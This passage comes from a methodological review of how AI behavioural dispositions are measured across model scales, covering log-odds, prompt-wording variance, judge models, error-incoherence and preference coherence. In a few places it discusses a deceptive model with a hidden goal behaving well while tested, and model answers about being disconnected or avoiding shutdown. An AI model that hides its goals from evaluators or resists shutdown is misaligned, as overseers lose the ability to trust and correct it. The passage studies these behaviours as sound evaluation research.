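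De Marez and colleagues argue that the raw gain of 10.75 is still the relevant measure of protection against flips, because flips occur in raw log-odds. This is right if the push has a fixed size, but if tuning scales up the push along with the margin, part of the gain adds no protection. The ratio of push to truth margin avoids this problem, because a flip occurs exactly when the ratio exceeds 1, and scaling both by the same factor leaves the ratio unchanged. Mean log-odds could similarly rise along a scaling ladder because larger models give more extreme probabilities, so a report should show the spread of the margins beside the curve.

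The typical margin can also be a poor guide to the flip rate. Under bribery, tuning improved the median margin by 7.19 but lowered the flip rate by only 0.7 percentage points. It prevented 327 flips and caused 301 new ones. The flip rate depends only on the items near zero, and the median item was far from zero.

### Resampling questions or models

Across all eight manipulations that endorsed a false answer, tuning lowered the flip rate from 23.3% to 16.3%. The 28,704 paired observations behind this comparison come from only 87 questions and 23 pairs of models, so De Marez and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in two ways. Resampling the questions gave a 95% interval of 5.2 to 8.9 points for the seven-point reduction. When they instead treated the model pairs as the sample, the effect was no longer reliable, because its direction depended on model size.

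A scaling claim requires evidence that other models would give a similar result, which resampling models provides. Resampling questions only shows whether the same models would give a similar result on other questions. The choice of method also affected conclusions about particular manipulations. The 9.1-point reduction for user beliefs held up under both methods, but the 6.3-point reduction for appeals to authority held up only when questions were resampled.

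### Practical limits

The most common obstacle to using log-odds is a count of zero, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. De Marez and colleagues set any rate below 0.001 to 0.001 before taking logits, which gives −6.9. A limit of 0.0001 would have given −9.2, and if a few models at one end of a ladder fall below the limit, this choice could change the slope considerably. Another common fix is to add 0.5 to both the number of answers that show the behavior and the number that don't. A model with no occurrences in 20 answers then gets −3.7, and one with none in 1,000 gets −7.6, so a difference in sample size looks like a difference in disposition.

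Fitting a logistic regression to the individual answers is usually better. The regression estimates the model's log-odds directly, and a zero count is evidence that the probability is low. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) used this approach on the product choices of agents built on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Its regression included a weak prior against extremely large effects, which helps keep the estimates finite.

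The order of averaging matters too. One can compute log-odds for each prompt and then average, or average the probabilities and then take the logit. Consider two models and two prompts:

| | p on prompt 1 | p on prompt 2 | Mean rate | Logit of the mean rate | Mean of the logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 10% | 10% | 10% | −2.2 | −2.2 |
| Large model | 0.1% | 30% | 15% | −1.7 | −3.9 |

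The mean rate and its logit rise with model size, but the mean of the logits falls. Both trends are correct, because the large model will show the behavior more often in total, but the fall on the first prompt is larger in log-odds than the rise on the second. A paper that reports a trend "in log-odds" should therefore specify whether it averaged before or after taking the logit.

Where companies withhold token probabilities, researchers can still estimate log-odds from sampled answers, but they can't measure the size of a large margin. If the log-odds in favor of the true answer are 6, the false answer has a probability of about 0.25%, and if they are 12, about 0.0006%. A hundred samples will usually contain no false answers in either case. On items far from the threshold, it would therefore be hard to detect the improvement that De Marez and colleagues found in base models.

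When a behavior takes several steps, no single token's probability measures how likely the behavior is. An agent can suppress a message through many sequences of words and actions, so the probability of one log is a poor guide to the chance of suppression. Järviniemi and colleagues instead fitted their regression to the verdicts that judge models gave on whole runs. This yields log-odds for the overall rate, but individual runs have no equivalent of the truth margin.

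### Which to report

Every report should include the rate and the counts used to calculate it, even if the rate's curve is hard to fit, because forecasts of incidents and comparisons with a safety limit depend on the rate.

Log-odds are better than rates for comparing effects between models with different baseline rates, and often for fitting a trend when rates are close to 0 or 1. Where token probabilities are available, margins also show changes that have not yet appeared in behavior. Reports of margins should include their spread and the share of items with margins near zero, since neither the mean nor the median shows how many answers are about to change.

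A forecaster may want to combine the two scales by predicting a smooth quantity from compute and then converting it into a rate. Held and colleagues did this for MMLU, fitting loss to compute and then accuracy to loss, and found that the second relationship also applied to models they had not trained. However, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found that a power law fitted directly to the logarithm of accuracy extrapolated better, because errors compound over two stages. Both results concern capabilities, so for a disposition it is sensible to try both methods on the smaller models and check which better predicts the rate in a larger model left out of the fit.

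## Averaging over prompt wording and format

Every p(x) depends on the exact text of the prompt x, including the text around the question. To measure how often a model agrees with a false claim, a researcher has to choose how to word the question, how to order the answer options, and how to label them, such as A and B or 1 and 2. An instruction-tuned model also needs a chat template, which marks where each turn begins and ends, and it often gets a system prompt, which gives standing instructions before the conversation. Any of these choices can change the measured disposition.

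Researchers first documented the problem on capability tests. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only formatting details such as separators, spacing, capitalization and the style of option labels on 53 tasks. Across ten random formats per task, the median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 accuracy points, and the gap reached 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B. In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) found that templates typically influence the raw scores behind a model's next-token probabilities more than the questions themselves do.

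Personality test results can also depend on the order of the questions. When *CAPE* (2025) varied this order, the profiles of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo stayed stable, but those of Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B shifted significantly, especially when questions about the same trait appeared together.

Averaging over prompt variants makes sense only if they all measure the same thing. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) requires variants to keep the task, the content, the form of the answer, the amount of reasoning and the scoring the same. Adding "it depends" as an option breaks this rule. In *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026), whether one measure of values showed a trend with capability depended on whether such options were included.

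### How wording changes a slope

Suppose five models are evenly spaced in log size from 1 to 100 billion parameters, and their average rate over all reasonable wordings rises by 10 points per tenfold increase in size. A researcher who uses only one wording might see any of the following:

| Effect of the wording | 1B | 3.2B | 10B | 32B | 100B | Slope per tenfold size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
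| None | 20% | 25% | 30% | 35% | 40% | 10 points |
| Adds 10 points to every model | 30% | 35% | 40% | 45% | 50% | 10 points |
| Differs from model to model | 28% | 19% | 33% | 26% | 44% | 7.8 points |
| Adds 12 points to the smallest model, shrinking steadily to 0 | 32% | 34% | 36% | 38% | 40% | 4 points |

If every model gets the same wording, and that wording shifts all their scores equally on the scale used for the fit, the slope does not change. For example, if a wording adds 1 to every model's log-odds, a model at 5% moves to 12.5% and one at 50% moves to 73%. The slope in log-odds stays the same, but the gap in rates grows from 45 percentage points to about 61.

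Shifts that differ from model to model are common, and they add noise that can make the slope steeper or flatter. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, tested 20 models on paraphrased instructions and found that replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the average performance of Flan-T5-large by 28% but raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%. Sclar and colleagues found that when either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one format, the other led by at least two points under another format with probability 0.14. In 76% of these reversals, both results were statistically significant on 1,000 examples, so a significance test that resamples only the examples cannot rule out a reversal under another format.

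A shift that changes steadily with size creates a false slope. The error is harder to notice because the points can still lie on a perfect line, as they do in the last row of the table. Testing more models under the same wording would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong slope.

### The error from a single wording

If wording effects are independent between models and have standard deviation σ, the standard error they add to a fitted slope is

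σ / √S, where S = Σ(x − x̄)²

Here x is the base-10 logarithm of model size. For five models evenly spaced over two orders of magnitude, x takes the values 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, so S is 2.5. If σ is 8 points, the standard error is 8/1.58, or about 5.1 points per tenfold increase in size. The researcher could easily miss a true slope of 5 points, or get its sign wrong. Averaging over 16 independent wordings divides σ by 4 and reduces the standard error to about 1.3 points.

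Eight points is fairly high. In Sclar and colleagues' study, the median gap between the best and worst of ten formats was 7.5 points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.4 if format effects are normally distributed. But a fifth of their tasks consistently had gaps of at least 15 points on the LLaMA-2 models, which on the same assumption implies a standard deviation of about 5 or more. For agents, the counterpart of wording is the harness, the software that supplies the system prompt, the tools and the loop in which the model acts. Messing reanalyzed 17 models under six harnesses on a benchmark of command-line tasks and estimated a model-specific harness effect of 3.5 points. On the five-model ladder, this would add 2.2 points to the standard error of the slope.

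More test questions do not reduce this error. Messing used judge models to predict votes on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of model answers, and computed 95% confidence intervals from a single judge with a single set of instructions. These intervals had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained the right value only 78% of the time, because the extra data narrowed them around an estimate that was slightly off.

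Adding wordings lowers the standard error more than adding models does. Testing ten models over the same range instead of five would lower it from 5.1 to 4.0 points, while testing the original five with a second wording would lower it to 3.6. Adding wordings also doesn't have to increase the number of model calls. A researcher with 3,200 prompts can put 200 of them in each of 16 wordings and assign the same prompts to the same wordings for every model.

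However, the wordings have to be independent. Sixteen light paraphrases of one sentence may all shift a given model's score in the same direction. If the effects of any two wordings on the same model correlate at 0.3, 16 wordings give a standard error of about 3.0 points instead of 1.3, and adding more wordings cannot bring it below 2.8.

### Whether larger models are less sensitive

If sensitivity to wording shrinks with model size, a wording change that shifts all models' scores in the same direction will shift those of small models more and create a false slope. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested this on eight models with changes that keep the question's meaning. The table shows the accuracy gap between the best and worst versions within each type of change, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

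| Model | Typos and other word-level changes | Extra characters around the prompt | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 2.4 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 9.3 | 7.6 | 1.2 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 3.3 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 1.6 | 5.7 |

Romanou and colleagues conclude that scale does not solve the problem. GPT-5, which they ran with minimal reasoning, is as sensitive to word-level changes as the smallest Qwen model. But within the Llama and Qwen families, the effect of word-level changes falls steadily with size. On a test full of such changes, accuracy would rise by roughly 2 to 2.5 points more per tenfold increase in size. The effect of extra characters does not fall steadily with size in the Qwen family, where the middle model is the most sensitive.

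The older evidence is also mixed. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, a large model for its time. The survey *Humanizing LLMs* (2025) reports that reliability on personality tests improved with size across three Flan-PaLM models of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) found a variance of 9.3 in the agreeableness scores of Llama 3.1 8B and 1.7 in those of DeepSeek, but the two models differ in much more than size.

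The most relevant study for dispositions is *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026). It gave 56 instruction-tuned models a 300-item personality inventory in which some items are reversed, so that agreement indicates less of the trait. For example, a person who agrees with "I worry about things" should disagree with "I keep my cool." Among nearly 21,000 people, those who agreed more with a trait's ordinary items tended to agree less with its reversed ones. Models that agreed more with the ordinary items tended to agree more with the reversed ones too, with correlations of 0.61 to 0.81. A bias toward one end of the scale, regardless of the item's content, accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models and 9–16% of the variation between people.

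In their model, a respondent with trait level θ and bias b gives an average answer of θ + b on ordinary items. If a share q of the items is reversed and the researcher flips their scores before averaging, the result is

score = θ + (1 − 2q)b

If no items are reversed, the score includes the full bias b. If θ is 3 on a five-point scale for every model, but b falls from 0.8 in the smallest model to 0.2 in the largest, the score falls from 3.8 to 3.2 and the disposition seems to weaken. Paraphrasing the items does not help, because the bias is the same for every paraphrase, but reversing half of the items removes it completely.

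Even a balanced test can mislead about the smallest models. Five of the 56 models gave the same number for every item. A balanced test places such a model exactly at the midpoint of the scale, so a curve that moves away from the midpoint as models grow may only show that larger models have begun to respond to the content. Among the 46 open models, which had 1 to 70 billion parameters, the magnitude of the bias correlated only weakly with the logarithm of parameter count (−0.14 to −0.25), and none of the correlations was statistically significant. The bias also went in both directions. In this sample, it therefore looks more like noise between models than a consistent false trend with size, but averaging over more wordings will not remove it.

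### Rigid scoring of answers

Some apparent sensitivity to prompt wording comes from how answers are scored. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. When a science exam was scored by ranking the answer options by probability, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a judge model scored the written answers instead, the standard deviation was half a point. Switching to the judge also raised the average rank correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92 for the four open models. On mathematics problems, where the scoring rules recognized different ways of writing the same expression, rules and judge gave almost equally stable rankings. Rule-based scoring is therefore adequate if it accepts every valid form of an answer.

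These results conflict less with *Brittlebench* than they seem to, because Hua and colleagues varied templates without adding typos, and most of the models in *Brittlebench* were also fairly stable under paraphrase. However, a total can stay stable while results on individual questions change. Human annotators checked the answers to 50 questions per benchmark and found that correctness was the same under all 12 templates for only 73% of them. Changes on the other questions largely canceled out in the average, so they do little harm to a mean rate, but they matter for any quantity based on individual prompts, such as the spread of p(x).

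Messing shows how rigid scoring can inflate the measured effect of prompt wording. On MMLU, accuracy varied only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings, and wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the estimated mean. A fifth wording didn't tell the model to answer with a letter, so many responses ran too long and were cut off. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised wording's share of the variance to 70%.

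Failures of this kind can easily produce a false slope in a scaling study, because small models tend to be worse at following format instructions. Suppose a small model and a large model both show a behavior in 40% of their readable answers, but 30% of the small model's answers are unreadable, compared with 2% of the large model's. If the scorer counts unreadable answers as absence of the behavior, the measured rates are 28% and 39%. Researchers should report the share of unreadable answers for each model and check that the trend does not depend on how they handle those answers.

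Judge models reduce this problem but are also sensitive to wording. *JudgeSense* (2026) argues that researchers have to measure how much sensitivity the judge adds. In a small test in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), one judge chose the same answer under two equivalent sets of instructions on eight of ten questions, and another did so on seven of ten. On a safety benchmark, Messing found that the wording of the judge's instructions alone explained less than 0.5% of the variance. The choice of judge explained 43.8%, and differences in how the wording affected each judge explained another 12.4%. A study that relies on a judge may therefore benefit more from adding a second and third judge than from adding more wordings.

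### Choosing a format because its curve is smooth

Held and colleagues were openly looking for an MMLU format that would produce smooth scaling. With answer letters alone, R², the share of variance explained by scale, was 0.28. The format they chose raised it to 0.61, close to the 0.68 they got with the answer text alone.

One objection is that a researcher who tries several formats and keeps the one in which scale explains the most is selecting for the result. Held and colleagues have a good answer for MMLU. There is strong independent reason to expect knowledge to improve with scale, so scatter around the trend is plausibly a fault of the measurement. The chosen format also kept almost all of the accuracy, and the relationship between loss and accuracy held for models from other developers.

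The objection is much stronger for a disposition, because the question is whether there is a trend at all. If a disposition does not change with size, R² should be near zero in every good format, so choosing the format with the highest R² rules out the correct answer. A high R² can also arise by chance. With five models, no true trend and normally distributed noise, a single format has about a 10% chance of an R² above 0.65, while the best of ten independent formats has a 65% chance. Choosing by R² can also favor a less accurate slope. In the earlier table of five models, where the true slope is 10 points, the wording with model-specific effects gives a slope of 7.8 points and an R² of 0.44, while the wording whose effect shrinks with size gives a slope of 4 points and an R² of 1.

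It is safer to judge formats by criteria that do not involve model size, such as the share of readable answers or whether two halves of the items rank the models in the same order. Another option is to choose the format on one set of behaviors and fit the curve on another. Held and colleagues came close to this by comparing formats on knowledge questions rather than on the statements behind their risk curves. In either case, the report should also show the curves from the rejected formats.

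### Estimating the components and buying wordings

A small pilot can estimate which of the effects is large, and therefore how many wordings a study needs. The first step is to sample wordings from a defined population. Sclar and colleagues generated formats from a grammar of separators, labels and capitalization. Mizrahi and colleagues had a language model write paraphrases and then checked them by hand, accepting 90% on one benchmark and 84% on another. Paraphrases that would fail such a check may change the question, so checking is worth the effort when the number of wordings is small.

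Every model should receive the same full set of wordings. If each model had its own set, the score shifts that a wording causes in all models would no longer cancel and would add to the noise in the slope. Chat templates are an exception, because each model is trained with a particular one. It is best to treat the template as part of the model and to avoid mixing families on one ladder.

The pilot also needs repeated answers to the same prompt. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which studies benchmarks scored by judge models, notes that a design with one run per combination cannot separate sampling noise from a real interaction, and uses three runs. Romanou and colleagues had only one run, so they treat their estimate of the variance due to wording as an upper bound.

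The next step is to fit a mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates a trend together with the variance of several random influences. For a scaling study, a suitable form is

y = μ + βx + u + φ + γx + δ + ε

In this equation, y is the measured disposition, preferably in log-odds if rates are near 0 or 1, x is the logarithm of model size, and β is the slope of interest. u is a model's own departure from the line, φ is the shift a wording causes in all models, γ is the change a wording makes to the slope, δ is a wording's effect specific to one model, and ε is the remaining noise. The equation needs similar terms for differences between test questions. Messing treats models as fixed effects because he does not generalize to other models, but a scaling law does, so u should be a random effect here.

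A report should list the variances of these terms, called the variance components. Which ones matter depends on the claim. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) separates relative error, which includes only interactions with the person being rated, from absolute error, which also includes shifts common to everyone. Similarly, one can ignore φ when estimating a slope but must count it when forecasting a rate.

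With W wordings and negligible sampling noise, the standard error of the slope is

√[(σᵤ² + σ_δ²/W)/S + σ_γ²/W]

Suppose the pilot on the five-model ladder gives standard deviations of 3 points for u, 8 points for δ, and 2 points per tenfold size for γ:

| Wordings | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the slope | 5.8 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

The first 16 wordings remove most of the avoidable error. After that, only more models or a wider range of sizes would help much, because adding wordings does not reduce u. These projections are rough, since five models provide little information about σᵤ. They also assume that γ averages to zero over the sampled wordings. If every wording shares a fault that affects small models more, such as a lack of reversed items or a scorer that rejects long answers, its effect becomes part of β and does not appear in any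 variance component.

Messing's projections for the safety benchmark level off similarly. Moving from one judge and one set of instructions to three of each would cut the standard error by 49% but require nine times as many judge calls. The full design of five sets of instructions, three judges and eight repetitions would require 120 times as many calls as the original and cut the error by only another 5%.

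## Measuring consistency across samples and situations

Researchers can also treat a model's consistency as the quantity to predict, but the word has at least three meanings:

| Kind | What changes between answers | What a consistent model does |
|---|---|---|
| Sample consistency | Only the random sampling | Answers the same prompt the same way each time |
| Situation consistency | The situation in the prompt | Shows the behavior at the same rate in each situation |
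| Preference coherence | The outcomes on offer | Makes choices that fit a single ranking |

A model can have one kind of consistency and lack the others. If it agrees with every user who claims to be an expert and with nobody else, it is perfectly consistent across samples but not across situations. If it always picks the first option, it is consistent across samples, but its choices contradict each other when the researcher swaps the options. Researchers separately use agreement coefficients to measure whether a model's stated values match its actions.

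### Splitting error into bias and variance

Many worries about advanced AI assume that it will pursue a wrong goal consistently. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) questioned this in a blog post on what he called the hot mess theory of misalignment, pointing out that an AI could also fail by pursuing no consistent goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned the idea into a measurement. They gave models the same question many times and split the error into two parts:

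error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the scatter of individual answers around that average. For a set of questions, the measure is the sum of the variances divided by the sum of the errors.

Suppose a model answers a question 30 times and is wrong 12 times. If a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right one as 0, the average squared error is 0.40. The average score is also 0.40, so bias² is 0.40² = 0.16. The remaining 0.24 is variance, and error-incoherence is 0.24/0.40 = 0.60. A model that gives the same wrong answer all 30 times has an error-incoherence of 0.

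Hägele and colleagues scored programming tasks this way, counting each unit test as passed or failed. For their main results on multiple-choice questions, they split the cross-entropy error in a similar way, and they found the same qualitative pattern with squared error.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks were two exam benchmarks (MMLU and the harder GPQA), the programming benchmark SWE-bench, and the AI-risk questions from the model-written evaluations, where the "right" answer is the one labeled as aligned. They took at least 30 samples per question. On o3-mini's GPQA answers, the average bias and variance settled at around 30 samples, though the values for individual questions had not necessarily settled by then.

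For the exam benchmarks, the 30 samples were three answers for each of ten sets of example questions, so the variance includes some sensitivity to the prompt as well as sampling noise. A researcher who wants to measure only sample consistency can compare the three answers within each set. However, the variance computed directly from n independent samples is, on average, only (n − 1)/n of the true variance. This makes it about 3% too low for 30 samples but 33% too low for three, so small samples need a correction.

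### Reasoning length and model size

The clearest result is that error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning that models wrote before answering. Hägele and colleagues found this on every task when they sorted questions by average reasoning length. On GPQA, the level of error-incoherence and its slope against reasoning length were nearly identical across Qwen3 model sizes, even though larger models made fewer errors.

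Models also reason longer on harder questions, so the researchers split the answers to each question at its median reasoning length. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence and similar accuracy. This controls for question difficulty but does not prove that longer reasoning causes the inconsistency. Short arguments may support only one or two of the options, while longer ones can support most of them. The longer answers would then vary more because of the question, regardless of the model.

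The results for model size are mixed. Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Error-incoherence fell with model size on the easy questions. On the hardest ones, it stayed flat or rose, but the results were noisy. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern, but Llama 3 showed no rise on the hardest MMLU questions. The grouping may contribute to the rise, because long reasoning is associated with inconsistent answers. Grouping by the largest model's reasoning length could therefore put questions on which that model happened to be inconsistent into the hardest group. An easy way to check this would be to group the questions by a smaller model's reasoning length.

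Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step toward the minimum of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, so error-incoherence rose. They conclude that the models learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably. But these models always chose the most likely token, so the variance came from 4,096 different starting points rather than from repeated samples.

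Averaging several answers reduces variance but leaves bias unchanged. In the example with 12 wrong answers out of 30, averaging four independent answers would cut the variance from 0.24 to 0.06 and error-incoherence from 0.60 to 0.27. Hägele and colleagues confirmed on o4-mini that variance falls in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged. They note that averaging is often impractical for agents because their actions can be irreversible.

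### A ratio that rises as errors fall

A critical forum post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that error-incoherence can be high when both bias and variance are tiny. Suppose a larger model is less likely to get each question wrong:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a wrong answer on every question | 40% | 10% |
| Bias² | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Variance | 0.24 | 0.09 |
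| Error-incoherence | 0.60 | 0.90 |

The large model is less biased and less variable, but its error-incoherence is higher. For a behavior that either occurs or does not, we can calculate how much of this comes from the rate alone. Let R be the rate of the behavior and W the share of the total variance, R(1 − R), that arises between samples of the same prompt. The rest of the variance is the spread of p(x) across prompts. If the right response is not to show the behavior, then under squared error

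error-incoherence = (1 − R) × W

In the earlier example of two models with a 10% rate, the model with the same probability on every prompt has W = 1 and an error-incoherence of 0.90, while the model that always shows the behavior on a tenth of prompts has 0 for both. If W stays at 0.6 along a ladder while the rate falls from 50% to 5%, error-incoherence rises from 0.30 to 0.57, although the balance between the two sources of variation has not changed.

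The formula also shows why error-incoherence needs a known right answer. If we count the behavior as right instead of wrong, error-incoherence becomes R × W. At a rate of 5%, it falls from 0.57 to 0.03 for the same data. The choice would be arbitrary for dispositions such as risk aversion, where neither more nor less is better in itself. W measures their consistency better because it is the same under either choice.

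Even exam answer keys may contain mistakes, though Hägele and colleagues assume they don't. If 2% of the answers in a key are wrong, a perfect model will be marked wrong on exactly those questions every time and have an error-incoherence of 0. This could explain part of the fall in error-incoherence on easy questions, where strong models make few real errors.

A scaling study should therefore plot bias² and variance separately, alongside the ratio. The ratio can rise because bias is falling quickly, which means systematic errors are shrinking, or because variance is growing, which means the model has become less reliable.

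### Exam errors and goals

Hägele and colleagues take their results as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. One objection, raised in the forum post, is that bias can also come from a lack of ability. The smallest transformers in the synthetic task missed the target because they could not follow the algorithm, not because they had a different goal. Sohl-Dickstein, a coauthor of the paper, replied that a lack of ability can cause an observed propensity. That is true if "propensity" covers any regularity in behavior, but a researcher studying goals needs to distinguish a lack of ability from a different goal, and the bias term combines them.

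A model that consistently gets a chemistry exam question wrong probably has a false belief about chemistry. Its bias will fall as it learns more chemistry, but that gives little evidence of what it would do if it had a chance to avoid shutdown.

The AI-risk questions are more relevant to behavioral dispositions. Claude Sonnet 4 switched between the two options on almost every sample of a question about being disconnected, though the researchers chose this example because its variance was among the highest. Error-incoherence also rose with reasoning length on these questions, but the published plots leave out question sets without noticeable trends. The size comparisons within model families use the exam benchmarks, so they do not show how error-incoherence on AI-risk questions changes with model size. For open-ended versions of the questions, the researchers measured only how much the answers'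 text embeddings varied. This does not measure error, since two acceptable answers can be quite different.

The two sides also disagree about deceptive models. Sohl-Dickstein argues that a model with a hidden goal would consistently produce the wrong outcome, which counts as bias. The forum post's author replied to another commenter that such a model could look friendly but "incoherent" while someone is measuring it. Both can be right, because if the model behaves well during tests, its few measured errors will mostly be accidents and its error-incoherence will be high. The bias would appear only in situations the tests don't include.

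Sohl-Dickstein conceded that parts of the original blog post were sloppy. The version that Hägele and colleagues revised after the criticism states that the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence is inconsistent. In another reply, the research team suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name and noted that the paper did not study whether errors within a single run are consistent. This matters for agents because one that pursues a different wrong goal in each run would have high error-incoherence, yet every run could be competent and harmful.

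Sohl-Dickstein still defends a link between intelligence and inconsistent errors, which he sees in two of three settings, the synthetic task and a survey. In the survey, five people ranked 60 entities, including animals, AI models and institutions, by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The entities ranked as smarter tended to be ranked as less coherent. But the six judged coherence by how well a single set of goals explains each entity's behavior, which is closer to preference coherence than to sample consistency. Neither setting measures the errors of language models on realistic tasks, so the mixed results from the model families deserve more weight.

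### Consistency across situations

The spread of p(x) measures situation consistency, but some of that spread is appropriate. For example, a model should refuse a dangerous request and answer a harmless one. People's traits can likewise include stable patterns of response to different situations. A change in behavior counts as inconsistency only if the change in the situation should not have mattered.

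In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested prompt changes that they thought should not matter. They had GPT-4o rewrite job application letters in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, to make 600 pairs. Five leading models then rated the letters. Telling the model that it was a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach significantly changed the preferred style on three of six cultural dimensions. Asking for reasons before the rating also significantly changed it on three dimensions, though not the same three.

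A career coach and a hiring manager may reasonably want different things from a letter, so it is best to decide before the test which features of the situation are irrelevant, vary those separately, and measure their share of the variance for each model on the ladder. The relevant features need their own curves, because a larger model may respond more strongly to them and so appear less consistent.

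Khan and colleagues also asked whether a model's answers on a few cultural dimensions predict its answers on the rest. They had the models answer a survey as people from 65 countries, grouped the countries by their answers on some of the dimensions, and compared those groups with groups based on all six. When they used only a few dimensions, the match was close to chance, which is a reason not to infer broad consistency from a narrow test. Data from human respondents had the same problem, so it is not specific to language models.

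### Preferences that fit a ranking

Preference coherence can be measured on questions that have no right answer. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The model had to reply with only "A" or "B" to say which it preferred. The researchers repeated the comparisons with the options in both orders and combined the answers into a probability that the model prefers one outcome to the other.

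They then fitted a model in which each outcome x has a utility drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The predicted probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time. A good fit to many pairs at once means that a single scale of value can summarize the choices.

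The fit improved with scale. Larger models were also more decisive, and less likely to prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x. The chance of such a cycle fell below 1% for the largest models. When models gave free-form answers to questions such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest chose the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The comparison includes models from many developers, and several of its plots use MMLU accuracy to measure scale, so it shows a trend with capability more than a scaling law for one training recipe.

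Part of the trend may come from sample consistency, because a model can produce fewer cycles by following the same ranking with less noise. Suppose a model has a perfect ranking of three outcomes but chooses the higher-ranked one in each pair only with probability q. If the three choices are independent, the chance of a cycle is q(1 − q), which is 25% for q = 0.5, 9% for q = 0.9 and 1% for q = 0.99.

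Position bias can have a similar effect. If a model always answers "A", averaging over both orders gives 50% on every pair, so the model looks indifferent. Similarly, a model that ignores the content of a balanced personality test scores at the midpoint. Reporting how often each model's choice depends on the order would show whether a decline in this bias explains part of the trend.

### Adding a neutral option

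Khan and colleagues challenged the result in *Utility Engineering* that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on two scales. It favored some countries over others on a four-point scale without a neutral option, but chose "No preference" for every pair on a five-point scale that included one.

This is strong evidence that the apparent ranking of countries depends on the format. It is weaker evidence against the trend in coherence, because Khan and colleagues tested only one model in this experiment and averaged ratings instead of fitting utilities. Indifference between all countries is also perfectly coherent, since a utility function can give them all the same value. Their result mainly undermines the inference that decisive forced-choice answers reflect strong underlying preferences.

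It is also unclear which format better reflects what GPT-4o would do. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that the model may deny such preferences when asked outright, and "No preference" could be a trained reply that does not guide its decisions. Khan and colleagues do not claim that such evaluations are fundamentally invalid. The next step is to repeat the full set of comparisons for every model, this time with a neutral option. The result could change, as suggested by the earlier example of a trend in values that depended on whether such options were included.

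### Why the two trends are compatible

The headlines "larger models have more coherent preferences" and "larger models are often more incoherent" describe different quantities, so they don't necessarily conflict. A model that reliably prefers a bad outcome has coherent preferences, and if we label the other outcome as right, its error is all bias, with no variance. Error-incoherence also depends only on the composition of the errors, not on how many there are.

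Both measures can rise when the answers vary less. In the table of exam errors, variance fell from 0.24 to 0.09 while error-incoherence rose from 0.60 to 0.90. If the same large model follows its own ranking of outcomes 95% of the time and the small one does so 70% of the time, the chance of a preference cycle is about 5% for the large model and 21% for the small one.

The tasks differ too. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to answer with a single letter, while Hägele and colleagues found the most inconsistent errors after long reasoning. A more direct comparison would have every model on one scaling ladder make the same preference choices with and without reasoning first. If preference cycles became more common with longer reasoning, and this effect was no weaker in larger models, the trend toward coherent preferences might apply only to quick answers.

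## Measuring how behavior changes with incentives and signs of testing

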